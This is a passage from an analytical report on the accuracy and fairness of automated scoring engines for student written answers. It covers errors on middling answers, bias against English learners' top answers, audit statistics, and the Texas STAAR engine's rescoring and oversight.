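Other research examines how language models represent answers internally. A model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and answers with similar embeddings are hard for the model to tell apart. In *Anna Karenina Strikes Again*, Gurin Schleifer, Beigman Klebanov and colleagues (2024) examined the embeddings of the 669 training answers to the same two biology questions. The title refers to Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike, while every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

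Experts had grouped the answers by the kind of error they contained, and teachers had ranked the groups from best to worst. The researchers measured how similar the embeddings in each group were, on a scale where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. On the smoking question, the median similarity was 0.920 between two answers in the best group and 0.755 between two in the worst. Similarity tended to fall as answers got worse, with a correlation between a group's rank and the similarity of its answers of −0.69 on this question and −0.63 on the other.

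The worst answers were also more similar to correct answers than to each other, with a median similarity of 0.852 to answers in the best group. Standard clustering methods could therefore find the correct answers fairly well, but mostly failed to separate kinds of error. Gurin Schleifer, Beigman Klebanov and Alexandron report the same pattern in *Uncovering Measurement Biases in LLM Embedding Spaces* (2025) and warn that it could make automated feedback less suitable for weaker students.

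Cong and colleagues offer some independent support from English-language data. Answers that were hard to grade tended to have embeddings unlike those of other answers and to match the model answer less well.

In the biology study, most engines did well on the worst answers and badly on the middling ones. The scattering of answers does not explain this pattern, because the worst answers are the most scattered and engines should therefore do worst on them. Hopeless answers are probably easier to score because an engine only has to detect that the required categories are missing, not identify the student's misconception. The scattering is a more serious problem for feedback than for scores.

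The evidence also comes from AlephBERT, a Hebrew model with 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers did not train it further on the answers, although scoring-engine developers normally would. They acknowledge that larger models may produce better embeddings.

### How far two questions can support the claim

The test set had 152 answers to each question, an average of about 14 per level, but the actual number per level ranged from about 6 to 28. This range is worked out from the averages in the results, since each must be a whole number of errors divided by a whole number of answers.

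An average over 14 answers is still precise enough to establish the main pattern. The GPT models' errors had a standard deviation of about one category, so the standard error of such an average is about 0.27. GPT-5.2's average errors at levels 6 and 10 differ by nearly three categories on question 1, and by a similar amount on question 2. Chance could more easily explain smaller differences, such as those between neighbouring levels or between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o.

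The larger doubt is whether the pattern holds for other questions. The two questions share a rubric and have almost the same logic, so they are closer to one test of the claim than to two. Students also answered them in ordinary lessons, with nothing at stake. In a high-stakes test, students might write longer answers or try to mention everything that could earn credit, which would change what a middling answer looks like.

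The second expert is also a demanding standard for the engines, because the two experts had agreed closely when they scored part of the training data together, with a kappa between 0.89 and 0.98 on every category. A testing programme with hundreds of raters would probably have more disagreement in the middle of the scale, so the engines' disadvantage might be smaller.

Another limitation is that Gurin Schleifer and colleagues used the same prompts for GPT-5.2 and Claude that some of them had developed for GPT-4o in an earlier study. This may be why GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4o. They also chose the examples at random, and suggest that including more middling answers might reduce the errors.

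Two results from Hardy's meta-analysis are relevant to how well the findings would generalise. GPT-type models agreed with human scorers less well on average than models with a BERT-like encoder. Also, how hard a task was for human experts to score had no observable effect on how well language models scored it. This second result concerned whole questions, not levels of quality, but it fits the finding that engines struggled with answers on which the experts agreed.

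*Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* (Sidali, Soret and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for some general models. The study used 902 answers from medical exams in Paris, which three specialists had marked as 0, 0.5 or 1. Claude Sonnet 4 reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.88 to 0.90 against the specialists' majority verdict, close to the 0.90 to 0.92 between pairs of specialists. GPT-5 reached 0.77 to 0.79, and GPT-4o about 0.3.

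These figures make it doubtful that all general models are poor at partial credit, but they do not rule out a weakness in the middle of the scale, because Sidali and colleagues did not report errors by level. Claude's average error was at most 0.07 of a mark, and marks came in steps of a half, so it could have mismarked up to 14 per cent of the answers. If a quarter of the answers deserved half marks and all the errors fell on them, more than half of those answers would have the wrong mark, yet overall agreement would be just as high.

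Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the biology experiment with the models released since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which may well make fewer errors. Existing data would also allow a more realistic test. *Evaluating Open-Ended High-Stakes Examinations with LLMs* (2026) compares GPT-4o's grades with the official ones for 1,016 students in Finland's national matriculation exam, and the same comparison could be made separately at each grade.

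### Unfairness or plain inaccuracy?

One objection to this approach is that uneven accuracy is not unfair. Every measuring instrument works better in some ranges than in others, and test specialists have a term for error that varies with the score, the conditional standard error of measurement. An engine's errors on half-right answers do not target particular students, since the same student may write a middling answer to one question and an excellent one to the next.

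Gurin Schleifer and colleagues reply that middling answers typically come from students whose understanding is still developing. These students can often use feedback better than weaker students can, and may be especially confused when an engine rejects something they got right. This is a good argument about classrooms, where the score guides what a student does next, but it applies less to admissions tests, where students may get no feedback.

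Measuring error at each level of response quality matters in high-stakes tests because errors on middling answers fall more heavily on students with partial knowledge, who will write such answers to most of the questions. Luck will then play a larger part in their results than in those of the best and worst students. They can avoid this only by knowing more, and how much they know is what the test is supposed to measure.

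In their 2024 paper, Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest that researchers investigate whether weaker learners should be a protected category in educational applications, like race or gender. That seems to go too far for scoring, because a test is meant to distinguish stronger answers from weaker ones, whereas it isn't meant to distinguish between races. But students at every level can reasonably expect their work to be scored with similar care.

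Uneven accuracy is most clearly unfair when the errors repeatedly affect the same students and influence a decision about them. An engine that is slightly less reliable on one question out of forty is more naturally called inaccurate than unfair. The auditor has to make the same measurements in either case.

### When the pass mark lies in the middle

When a test has a pass mark, some scoring errors matter far more than others. Suppose 1,000 students take a test marked from 0 to 10, with a pass mark of 6. Of these, 200 deserve a 5, 200 deserve a 6, and the other 600 deserve at most 2 or at least 9. An engine scores 50 students one point too high and 50 one point too low.

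If all the errors fall on the 600 students at the ends, nobody's result changes. If they fall evenly on the students who deserve a 5 or a 6, 25 students wrongly pass and 25 wrongly fail. Exact agreement is 90 per cent in both cases, and the average squared error is the same. When the pass mark is in the middle of the scale, an engine with mid-range degradation is therefore least reliable where errors are most likely to change results.

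Whether errors raise or lower the total also matters. GPT-5.2 made about three errors on answers to question 1 that contained six categories. Three errors cannot cancel out completely, so an answer with exactly three must receive the wrong total. With a pass mark of 6, half of these answers would fail if each error were equally likely to raise or lower the total. If every error gave undeserved credit, none of them would fail, but a typical answer with only four categories, on which GPT-5.2 made about two errors, would reach 6 and pass.

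Combining several questions reduces the error as a share of the total score only if the errors go both ways. With three random errors per answer, the standard deviation is 1.7 points out of 10 (17 per cent) for one question and 4.9 points out of 80 (6 per cent) for eight. But an engine that gives middling answers one extra point each adds 8 points out of 80, the same 10 per cent as on a single question. A longer test would therefore reduce the role of luck for students near the pass mark, but it would not correct an engine that is consistently lenient or harsh towards them.

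Gurin Schleifer and colleagues propose that engines score the clearly good and clearly bad answers while people score the rest. With a mid-range pass mark, people would then score the answers for which human judgment matters most, provided that the engine can recognise which answers are middling.

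## Errors that appear only when group and response quality are combined

A scoring engine can score most English learners accurately and still under-score the few who write excellent answers. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in the California Science Test, where human raters score eighth-graders' short answers 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14 per cent of the answers. On the median question, only 3.76 per cent of their answers earned a 2, or less than 1 per cent of all answers.

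A group average is almost useless for detecting errors on rare answers. Suppose 38 of 1,000 learners' answers deserve a 2, and the engine scores each of these half a point too low and all the others correctly. The group's mean falls by 38 × 0.5 / 1,000, or 0.019 of a point. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the standardized mean difference (SMD) is about −0.02, well within the usual limit of 0.10. Even if the engine gave all 38 answers a 0, the SMD would be only −0.095, and the engine would still pass.

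### Why training neglects rare answers

A developer trains an engine to make the average error on the training answers as small as possible. That average is

average error = (learners' share × learners' average error) + (other students' share × their average error).

Training changes the weights in small steps, and each group influences a step in proportion to its share of the answers. Learners' top-scoring answers are a small share, so they have very little influence.

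Wang and colleagues trained their engines on roughly 1,400 answers per question to simulate questions with little data. At the median rate, about eight of those would be top-scoring answers by learners. Suppose the engine started treating fluent scientific phrasing as a sign of a top answer. If this corrected the scores of ten answers by other students but made the engine misscore all eight by learners, the average error would fall, so training would favour the change.

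The number of examples matters as well as their share. With 100 times as much data, learners' top-scoring answers would still be under 1 per cent of the total, but there would be about 800 of them. A flexible engine could then learn to recognise correct ideas in learners' wording without becoming less accurate for anyone else.

### Bias amplification on five questions

Wang and colleagues measured whether engines widen the gap between the groups' chances of a top score:

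bias amplification = (gap in machine scores) − (gap in human scores).

Each gap is the percentage of other students' answers that get a 2, minus the percentage of learners' answers that do. If raters give a 2 to 24 per cent of other students' answers and 4 per cent of learners', the human gap is 20 percentage points. If the engine gives a 2 to 25 per cent and 3.8 per cent respectively, its gap is 21.2 points and the amplification is 1.2 points.

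A false high is an answer that only the engine scores 2, and a false low is one that only the raters score 2. With both expressed as percentages of all the group's answers,

bias amplification = (other students' false highs − learners' false highs) + (learners' false lows − other students' false lows).

The study used five questions with about 200,000 answers each, including about 30,000 by learners. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on 1 per cent of the training data, ten times for each question. Amplification averaged 1.2 points and was positive on every question.

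The researchers then added 20 synthetic answers to each training set. GPT-4o rewrote the scientific content of another student's top-scoring answer in the language patterns of a real learner's answer, and a second model filtered out results that looked artificial. The table shows averages over the ten training runs and includes a comparison in which the researchers instead added 20 real top-scoring answers by learners.

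| Question | Extra gap in mean score, before (points) | Extra gap, with synthetic answers | Amplification, before (percentage points) | Amplification, with synthetic answers | Amplification, with real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.008 | 0.97 | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 1.32 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.003 | −0.004 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
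| 5 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 1.35 | 0.50 | 1.31 |

Synthetic answers reduced average amplification from 1.19 to 0.67 points, while real answers reduced it to 0.90. QWK changed by less than 0.003 on every question. Question 4 got slightly worse with either kind. Results also varied a lot between training runs. On question 5, amplification averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.87 between runs, so a testing programme that trained one engine could easily get a worse result than the average.

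### Where the amplification comes from

Wang and colleagues conclude that scoring engines give learners' best answers scores that are too low. However, they do not report erroneously high and erroneously low scores separately, so the amplification could have another cause.

Suppose raters again give the top score of 2 to 24 per cent of other students' answers and 4 per cent of learners' answers. The engine scores 5 per cent of the other students' top answers and 25 per cent of the learners' top answers too low. These false lows make up 1.2 per cent of all other students' answers and 1.0 per cent of all learners' answers, so they contribute −0.2 points to the amplification, even though the engine is five times as likely to underscore a learner's top answer. Because learners have so few top answers, much of the measured amplification probably comes from undeserved top scores for other students.

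Even an engine that ignores group could amplify the gap in top scores between learners and other students. For example, 35 per cent of other students' answers and 25 per cent of learners' might deserve a 1, while the share deserving a 2, the top score, is 20 points higher among other students. If the engine raises a fifth of the 1s to 2 and misses 5 per cent of top answers in both groups, amplification is 0.2 × 10 − 0.05 × 20, or 1 point. The study therefore shows that the engines widened the gap, but not that they treated equally good answers differently. Comparing the percentage of top answers that the engine misses in each group would be a better test of unequal treatment.

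### Tests that combine group and quality

The most direct check is a table of the engine's average error for each group at each human score. For the engine that under-scores 38 answers, the table would show errors of 0, 0 and −0.5 for learners and 0 at every score for other students.

The auditor should compare groups only at the same human score. An engine can err only by under-scoring an answer with the top human score and only by over-scoring one with the bottom score, as Feser and Tschisgale (2026) point out in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*. A negative error on learners' best answers is therefore suspicious only if it is larger than the error on other students' best answers.

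Feser and Tschisgale compared 11 scoring methods with an expert's scores for 116 German ninth-graders' explanations of why two astronauts can hear each other only when their helmets touch. At the same expert score for understanding, each one-point drop in language quality, on a scale from 0 to 4, was associated with 1.3 to 3.9 times higher odds of a score that was too low. The association was significant for only five methods, but it had the same direction for all 11. The 11 included GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, which had no training on students' answers. If the pattern is real, a shortage of such answers in an engine's training data cannot be the whole cause.

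The table should also show the direction of errors, because accuracy alone can mislead. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* found that the engine's overall agreement with raters was similar for all 11 first languages, at 76 to 80 per cent. Among medium-band essays, agreement was 92 per cent for Japanese speakers and 64 per cent for German speakers, while in the high band it was much higher for German speakers. Yet European-language speakers had a fairly steady advantage over East Asian speakers across the bands, at 0.21, 0.33 and 0.30 of a point. This advantage pushed some of the German speakers' medium essays into the high band and kept some of the Japanese speakers' high essays out of it.

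A regression can test formally whether a group difference changes with quality:

M = a + b × H + c × group + d × (group × H).

Here c is a shift that applies at every score, and d is the difference in slope. Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, use a version for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an answer gets a 2. They call a disparity uniform if the odds ratio between the groups is constant, and nonuniform if it varies with response quality.

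A regression without d would estimate only the average shift of −0.019 in the example. Adding d helps, but a straight line cannot stay flat from 0 to 1 and then drop. If the other 962 learners' answers were 700 zeros and 262 ones, the line would estimate the error at the top score as −0.19, while the table would show the full −0.5.

Both methods still need a correction for rater error, because that error could make even a perfect engine seem to score learners' best work too low. Johnson and McCaffrey's structural equation model makes this correction and also lets slopes differ by group. But their penalised fitting targets average group effects, so it would do little to reduce an error that affects 38 answers in 1,000.

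An auditor who doesn't know which groups to examine can search for them. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) describes a program that sorts answers by a characteristic such as age, adds up each error's difference from the average error, and finds where the running total is furthest from zero. If that deviation is larger than chance would explain, the program splits the answers there and searches each part again. A similar test on squared errors can detect groups that an engine scores erratically. If the auditor included human score as a characteristic, the program could in principle split by score and then by group, isolating learners' top answers.

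### Does the balance of training data matter?

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), who include five of the six BRIDGE researchers, reached a more reassuring conclusion about the same science test in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*. They trained BERT on equal numbers of answers from English learners alone, other students alone, a natural mix of the two groups and an equal mix. They compared the gap between the groups' average machine scores with the gap in human scores.

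| Learners' answers per question | Human gap (median) | Natural mix | Equal mix | Learners only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 | 0.539 | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.521 |
| About 1,000 | 0.329 | 0.345 | 0.311 | 0.283 |
| About 200 | 0.490 | 0.466 | 0.373 | 0.143 |

Only the last two figures in the bottom row differ significantly from the human gap. Both are smaller, but that does not necessarily mean the engines are fairer. The engine trained only on about 200 learners' answers had a median accuracy of 54 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the engine trained on the natural mix.

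Guo and colleagues conclude that engines with enough training data do not distort the gap. The evidence for the middle row is weak because it covers only five questions. With so few, their test cannot produce a p-value below 0.0625, even if an engine widens the gap on all five.

The two studies are consistent. In BRIDGE, too, the engines changed the gap in average scores by less than 0.03 of a point. Guo and colleagues did not break the errors down by score, so their results provide little evidence about errors on learners' best answers.

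### Estimating error in small cells

Dividing answers by both group and score leaves very few in some categories. Wang and colleagues report that among questions with about 200 learners' answers, roughly 60 per cent have ten or fewer that earned a 2. If the developer sets aside a fifth of the answers for testing, the test set for such a question will usually contain at most two or three that earned a 2. Even if an engine scored all three correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy on them would run from 29 to 100 per cent.

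To estimate a miss rate of about 20 per cent to within 10 percentage points, an auditor needs about 61 top-scoring answers. Finding that many at the median rate requires about 1,600 answers by learners, or 11,500 by all students. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* notes that the American professional standards for testing require testers to report precision separately wherever they cannot defend the assumption that it is uniform. With cells this small, a programme may be unable to report a useful figure.

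Pooling similar cells makes estimates more precise but can hide differences between them. In the TOEFL data, the engine put only 3 of 15 low-band essays by German speakers in the right band, a rate of 20 per cent with a confidence interval of roughly 7 to 45 per cent. Pooling the 321 low-band essays by speakers of all four European languages narrows the interval to 43 to 54 per cent, but hides the variation between languages, from 20 per cent for German speakers to 54 per cent for Italian speakers. An auditor can also pool questions, but the result is then an average over those questions and may hide a serious fault in one.

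Empirical Bayes methods are a compromise between separate and pooled estimates. They move each cell's estimate towards the average of all cells, and move it further when the cell is small:

adjusted error = w × (cell's error) + (1 − w) × (average error),

w = (variance between cells) / (variance between cells + sampling variance of the cell).

Suppose the true average error varies between cells with a standard deviation of 0.1 around a mean of zero, and individual scoring errors within a cell have a standard deviation of 0.5. Shrinking each cell's estimate toward that mean changes an observed average error of −0.40 to −0.10 in a cell of eight answers and to −0.36 in a cell of 200. Shrinkage prevents many false alarms, but it can also make a severe error in a rare cell look harmless.

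Casabianca and colleagues mention recent work that uses this approach to estimate SMDs for groups that would otherwise be too small to assess. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring*, published online in December 2025, turns the approach into a test that also uses loss functions, which assign penalties to wrong conclusions. It reports that this test is more robust than traditional methods in small samples. But these methods do not remove the uncertainty. *Reasonable uncertainty* (2025) examined empirical Bayes studies of discrimination and found that some of their results did not hold up once it accounted for sampling error.

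### Are synthetic answers a sound repair?

Synthetic answers are worth trying when real ones are scarce. Bulut and colleagues suggest the simpler step of oversampling small groups, but in the BRIDGE experiment, duplicating learners' top answers left average amplification almost unchanged, at 1.17 points, and paraphrasing them raised it to 1.31. Copies and paraphrases contain little new information about how learners write good answers.

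However, the researchers gave every synthetic answer a 2 without asking a rater to check it. If GPT-4o lost some of the science while rewriting, the engine would be trained to give learners top scores they hadn't earned. Learners would then receive more false highs, which the amplification formula would count as an improvement.

It is also unclear whether the improvement came from imitating learners. Badola and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write essays in the style of students from particular racial and ethnic groups, then added essays for every group except White students to an engine's training data. The SMD for White students still fell, from 0.14 to between −0.01 and 0.08, depending on the set of essays. Imitating other groups' writing probably doesn't explain that drop, and Badola and colleagues do not know what does. A useful comparison for BRIDGE would be to add 20 synthetic top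 answers written in other students' style. If amplification fell just as much, learners' language would not be the reason.

The method also assumes that a model can separate an answer's content from its language. Wang and colleagues accept that this may fail when language is part of what the test measures, which makes the method a poor fit for tests such as the TOEFL. Even in science, English learners have many first languages and levels of English, and the filter checked only whether an answer looked like a student's work.

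A large testing programme may not need synthetic answers. On these five questions, training data was scarce only because the researchers had set aside 99 per cent of it. A smaller programme could have raters score the synthetic answers before using them, but it should still audit the engine on real answers, because an engine could score GPT-4o's imitations of English learners accurately and still under-score real learners.

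## Tests in use: acceptance rules, monitoring and rescoring

Before an engine scores real students' responses, a testing programme has to decide how much disagreement with human raters it will accept. PARCC, the American school testing programme, required exact agreement of at least 65 per cent and a QWK of at least 0.70. It also set a minimum of 0.40 for ordinary kappa, which counts large and small disagreements equally. A further rule limited how far an engine's agreement with human raters could fall below the agreement between two human raters. For exact agreement, the limit was 5.25 percentage points.

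A limit on how far an engine's agreement with human raters can fall below the raters' agreement with each other is easiest to meet where raters agree least. On one fourth-grade reading question in Texas, two raters gave the same score only 67.9 per cent of the time, so an engine could pass by matching a rater's score 62.7 per cent of the time. A fixed minimum, such as PARCC's 65 per cent, prevents an engine from passing with agreement that low.

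For fairness, acceptance rules usually add a limit on the standardized mean difference (SMD). This was the only fairness check in the US national assessment's reading contest, even though it can fail an engine that ignores group membership and pass one that is biased.

None of these rules limits the error at any particular score. Suppose raters give 400 answers a 0, 200 a 1 (half right) and 400 a 2. An engine scores every 0 and 2 correctly but gives half of the 1s a 0 and the other half a 2. Exact agreement is 80 per cent, QWK is 0.89, and the human and machine means are equal. If the same happens in every group, every SMD is zero. The engine still passes as long as two raters agree on no more than 85 per cent of the answers.

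### How Texas divides the work

Texas has published unusually detailed records of a scoring engine in use. A redesign of its STAAR school tests, which affect the A–F ratings of schools and districts, gave them six to seven times as many written questions. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 but expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, because the engine had begun scoring in December 2023.

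The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.69 million answers to 16 short questions and eight essay questions. The scoring engine scored all of them, but human raters gave the final score for 28.2 per cent. The table shows what happened to the answers.

| Route | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random check by a rater | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Unusual answer, sent to an expert | 1.6% | 3.7% |
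| Low confidence, sent to a rater | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| Automatic zero, no rater | 1.8% | 10.0% |
| Engine's score stands | 70.4% | 60.8% |

Raters do not see the engine's score, so the random check is a fair test of agreement. Two raters score every essay they receive, and a second rater scores a quarter of the short answers. The agency reviewed the results daily. After testing ended, its contractor retrained the engine on some of that spring's answers and rescored everything.

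A second statistical model selects answers for raters by estimating the chance that the engine's score matches the final human score. Raters then score the tenth of answers with the lowest estimates. The original and retrained engines each flagged about a tenth of the answers, and together they flagged about 16 per cent.

This rule is weak because it sends a fixed share of answers to raters, however well the engine performs. The engine's exact agreement with raters on the quality of ideas was lowest for the fourth-grade and tenth-grade essays, at 49 and 50 per cent, yet these essays also had the smallest shares of low-confidence answers sent to raters, at 12.4 and 12.0 per cent. A rule based on the estimated chance of an error would have sent raters more answers where the engine was weakest.

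Essays automatically receive a zero if they have fewer than nine words, are refusals, are mostly in Spanish, or have at least 80 per cent of their text matching the passage or instructions. Most of these essays probably deserve a zero, but the agency left them out of its accuracy statistics and did not break them down by student group. As a result, a tenth of all essays, and about 16 per cent of third-graders' essays, had neither a human reader nor a fairness check.

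Experts still read answers that are flagged because they consist largely of words that were not in the engine's training data. The experts gave nearly all of these answers a zero, and the agency is considering whether to stop sending them for expert reading. That would save little and could harm some of the youngest writers. Of the 1,868 third-grade essays with this flag, about 56 (3 per cent) earned some credit for their ideas.

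### What the state's checks found

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) said that the engine had to agree with raters as often as raters agree with each other. The rules for spring 2024 were looser. On short answers, the engine's exact agreement with raters could be up to 5.25 points lower than agreement between raters, and its QWK up to 0.10 lower. Essays needed only a QWK of 0.70, with no minimum for exact agreement. The SMD could be up to 0.15 in either direction.

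The agency concluded that scoring was accurate, reliable and fair because every question met these criteria in the random sample. On short answers, the engine matched the final human score 87.1 per cent of the time, while two human raters matched each other 84.8 per cent of the time. This comparison slightly favours the engine, because an expert settles the final score when two raters disagree, making it less noisy than a single rater's score.

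One tenth-grade reading question shows how much the verdict can depend on the sample.

| Answers checked | Two raters agree | Engine and final score agree | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from training | 84.1% | 77.0% | −7.1 |
| Full random sample | 84.1% | 79.5% | −4.6 |
| English learners in the random sample | 83.6% | 77.8% | −5.8 |
| Boys in the random sample | 84.2% | 78.6% | −5.5 |
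| Low-confidence answers | 76.6% | 59.6% | −17.0 |

The question failed on the answers held back from training and passed on the full random sample. The random sample is much larger, but the contractor had used nearly a quarter of the sample's answers to this question to build the engine. An engine usually does better on answers used to build it, so the failure deserves more weight than the agency gave it in describing the result as close to the threshold.

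The same question failed for English learners and boys even in the random sample. Every other short question passed for all seven groups the agency checked: girls, boys, Black, Latino and White students, economically disadvantaged students, and English learners. The agency published no results for Asian students or students with disabilities.

The Texas Education Agency also applied its standardised mean difference limit of 0.15 to student groups, although Williamson and colleagues had recommended 0.10 for them. On one third-grade reading question, the engine scored all seven groups between 0.11 and 0.15 of a standard deviation higher than raters did, so every group would have failed the stricter limit. But this gap varied by at most 0.04 between groups, which shows that the engine was generally lenient rather than favouring particular groups.

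Raters and the engine can distribute scores differently even when the SMD is good, as they did for ideas on the fifth-grade essay. The average score was almost the same, 1.73 out of 6 from raters and 1.75 from the engine.

| Score for ideas | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 47% | 9% | 10% | 9% | 13% | 7% | 5% |
| Engine | 38% | 18% | 13% | 10% | 11% | 7% | 4% |

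At least 9 per cent of the essays got a zero from raters but some credit from the engine. Since the averages are nearly equal, the engine must have scored other essays too low. The agency published the overall score distributions but not the engine's error at each human score, so nobody outside the agency can tell which essays lost points. It already has the scores needed to publish these errors and could also break them down by student group.

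### What sending answers to raters achieves

The engine's exact agreement with the final human score fell from 87.1 per cent in the random sample to 72.5 per cent on low-confidence short answers. Agreement between two raters fell less, from 84.8 to 78.9 per cent. The confidence model therefore identified answers that were hard for raters to score and especially hard for the engine. On low-confidence ninth-grade essays, the engine gave an average of 1.83 out of 4 for grammar and spelling, while raters gave 2.27.

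The published averages allow an estimate of the benefit. About 18 per cent of the short answers outside the random sample had low confidence. If the share was the same in the random sample, the engine agreed with the final score on about 90 per cent of the sample's other answers, the kind for which its score normally stands. For the difficult tenth-grade question, the same calculation gives about 84 per cent for the engine and 86 per cent for two raters, which reduces the gap from 4.6 percentage points to about 2.

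According to the agency's 2023 account, low-confidence answers are often on the border between two scores. Many of them also appear to be middling answers, based on the 2024 figures. On all eight essays and all eight two-point questions, the raters' scores were less spread out for low-confidence answers than for the random sample, so fewer were at the extremes. This is close to the division of labour that Gurin Schleifer and colleagues proposed, in which people score the middling answers.

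Sending an answer to a rater does not guarantee the right score. When two raters scored low-confidence answers to two-point questions, they disagreed on 22 to 39 per cent of them. Most such answers had only one rater, whose score became final. Assigning a second rater to low-confidence answers would probably improve accuracy more than assigning one to answers chosen at random.

### Did the engine cause a rise in zeros?

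The first tests scored by the engine, in December 2023, prompted complaints about zeros. According to Texas AFT, a teachers' union, about eight in ten answers in English II, a high-school course, scored zero. The previous spring, when only people scored the test, about a quarter did. The union compared this with Ohio, where school districts had also reported a suspicious number of zeros after computers scored their tests.

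State officials replied that many students who take the test in December are retaking it after failing. This plausibly explains at least part of the difference, since the two rounds tested different students.

Zeros had also risen before the state began using the engine. Texas Public Radio (2024) reports that the share of Houston fourth-graders who scored zero in writing rose from about 5 per cent in 2021 to about 54 per cent in 2023. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts* notes that people scored all the spring 2023 tests. The state had changed the essay questions and their rubrics in the redesign, which probably explains much of the rise.

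In spring 2024, the engine gave a zero for ideas less often than raters did on all eight essays, which is further evidence that it does not generally give too many zeros. But this comparison excludes the automatic zeros and concerns a retrained engine, so it does not establish how accurately the engine scored the December 2023 essays. The best evidence on that would be raters' scores for a random sample of those essays.

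### Why rescoring requests do not settle the matter

Districts can ask for a person to rescore an answer. Rescoring requests for reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, as Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 scores. The engine had given 58 per cent of the original scores, and people had given the rest.

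The engine scores far more answers than people do, so its 58 per cent share of the increases does not show that it is worse. If it still scored about 72 per cent of answers, as in spring 2024, human scores were raised at nearly twice the rate of engine scores.

That does not show that the engine is better, either. The answers people score first include the low-confidence ones, on which another rater is more likely to disagree. Districts also choose which answers to send. They have reason to pick answers that look underscored or come from students just below a cut-off, but no reason to send an answer that scored too high.

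Rescoring would raise some scores even if nobody had made an unusual mistake. On the two-point questions in spring 2024, two raters disagreed on about 24 per cent of answers. If the second rater gave the higher score in half of those cases, rescoring would raise about 12 per cent of scores with answers chosen at random. In 2026, about 21 per cent of rescoring requests led to a higher score. Districts choose cases that seem likely to gain, so ordinary disagreement between raters could explain much of that figure.

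In Dallas, scores rose on about a third of several thousand rescored tests. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* quotes a court opinion by Judge Brister, who was not persuaded that the increases proved a fault. He reasoned that rescoring shows whether the engine and a person agree, but not which is right.

He is correct that one new score cannot settle what an answer deserves. But Texas treats the human score as final whenever it has one, so under the state's rule a raised score corrects the earlier one. The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about 27,200 students received extra credit that year. That figure is higher than the 13,300 raised after reviews of reading tests, probably because it includes other kinds of rescoring.

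The state could compare the engine with human scorers fairly by drawing random samples of answers scored by each, matched for difficulty. Several experts would rescore the answers without knowing whether the engine or a person had scored them first, and the state would count decreases as well as increases. The existing random check is already much better evidence than the rescoring requests, because people make requests when a score looks wrong to them.

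### The state's defence, and who gets a second look

Menchaca also reports the agency's case for the engine. Its spokesperson, Jake Kobersky, said that scoring essays by hand would take four to five times as many scorers, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. He also said that human experts drive the system's scoring. Officials say the engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT because it does not learn from one answer to the next.

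Cost is a serious reason to use an engine, but it is not evidence that the engine is accurate. The agency's best evidence of accuracy is the random check, which found agreement close to that between raters on most questions. The distinction from ChatGPT is accurate, but it doesn't show that the engine is fair, because the engine learned from human scores and could have learned the raters' prejudices as well.

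Rescoring on request raises its own fairness problem, because it corrects errors only in answers that someone asks to have rescored. Texas Assessment's *Reporting Events* lists a charge of $50 for each request that does not improve a score. At the 2026 success rate, a district would pay about $190 for every score raised. A district with spare money and staff can submit thousands of answers, while a student with the same scoring error in a poorer district may never get a second reading.

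House Bill 8, which the Texas Legislature passed in 2025, partly addresses this. The state must automatically rescore a student's writing if one more point would lift the student to the next performance level, and an amendment specified that districts would not pay. The requirement begins in the 2027–28 school year, but the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* announced that rescoring would start early, with the high-school tests of December 2025. The state's 2026 data files for grades 3 to 8 have a new field for automatic rescoring, so the practice seems to have spread to younger students.

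Automatically rescoring responses just below a cut-off is a sensible use of raters' time, since an error of one point matters most there. It also no longer depends on a district's budget. But because students just above the cut-off are not rescored, the policy can only raise results. Suppose 100 students are one point short of a level and another 100 have just reached it, and a new reading would move a fifth of each group across the line by chance. Rescoring the first group lifts 20 students, while the 20 in the second group who would have dropped keep their result. The policy therefore reduces wrongful failures but not wrongful passes. A state may reasonably prefer that, but a rise in pass rates after automatic rescoring would not show that the engine's scores had been too low.

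Some legislators wanted to go further. In *H.B. No. 5282*, Hinojosa (2025) proposed prohibiting AI scoring of written answers in the state's tests, with some exceptions. The engine was still scoring answers in 2026.

### Standards, laws and regulators

Texas's acceptance limits come from industry practice. The main professional guidance in the United States is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional associations published in 2014. Under the *Standards*, developers who use scoring algorithms should document both the characteristics of answers at each score level and the basis for using the algorithm. There should also be evidence that scores of written answers are valid for relevant subgroups. An audit by group and by score would suit both recommendations well, but the *Standards* are not law and set no maximum error.

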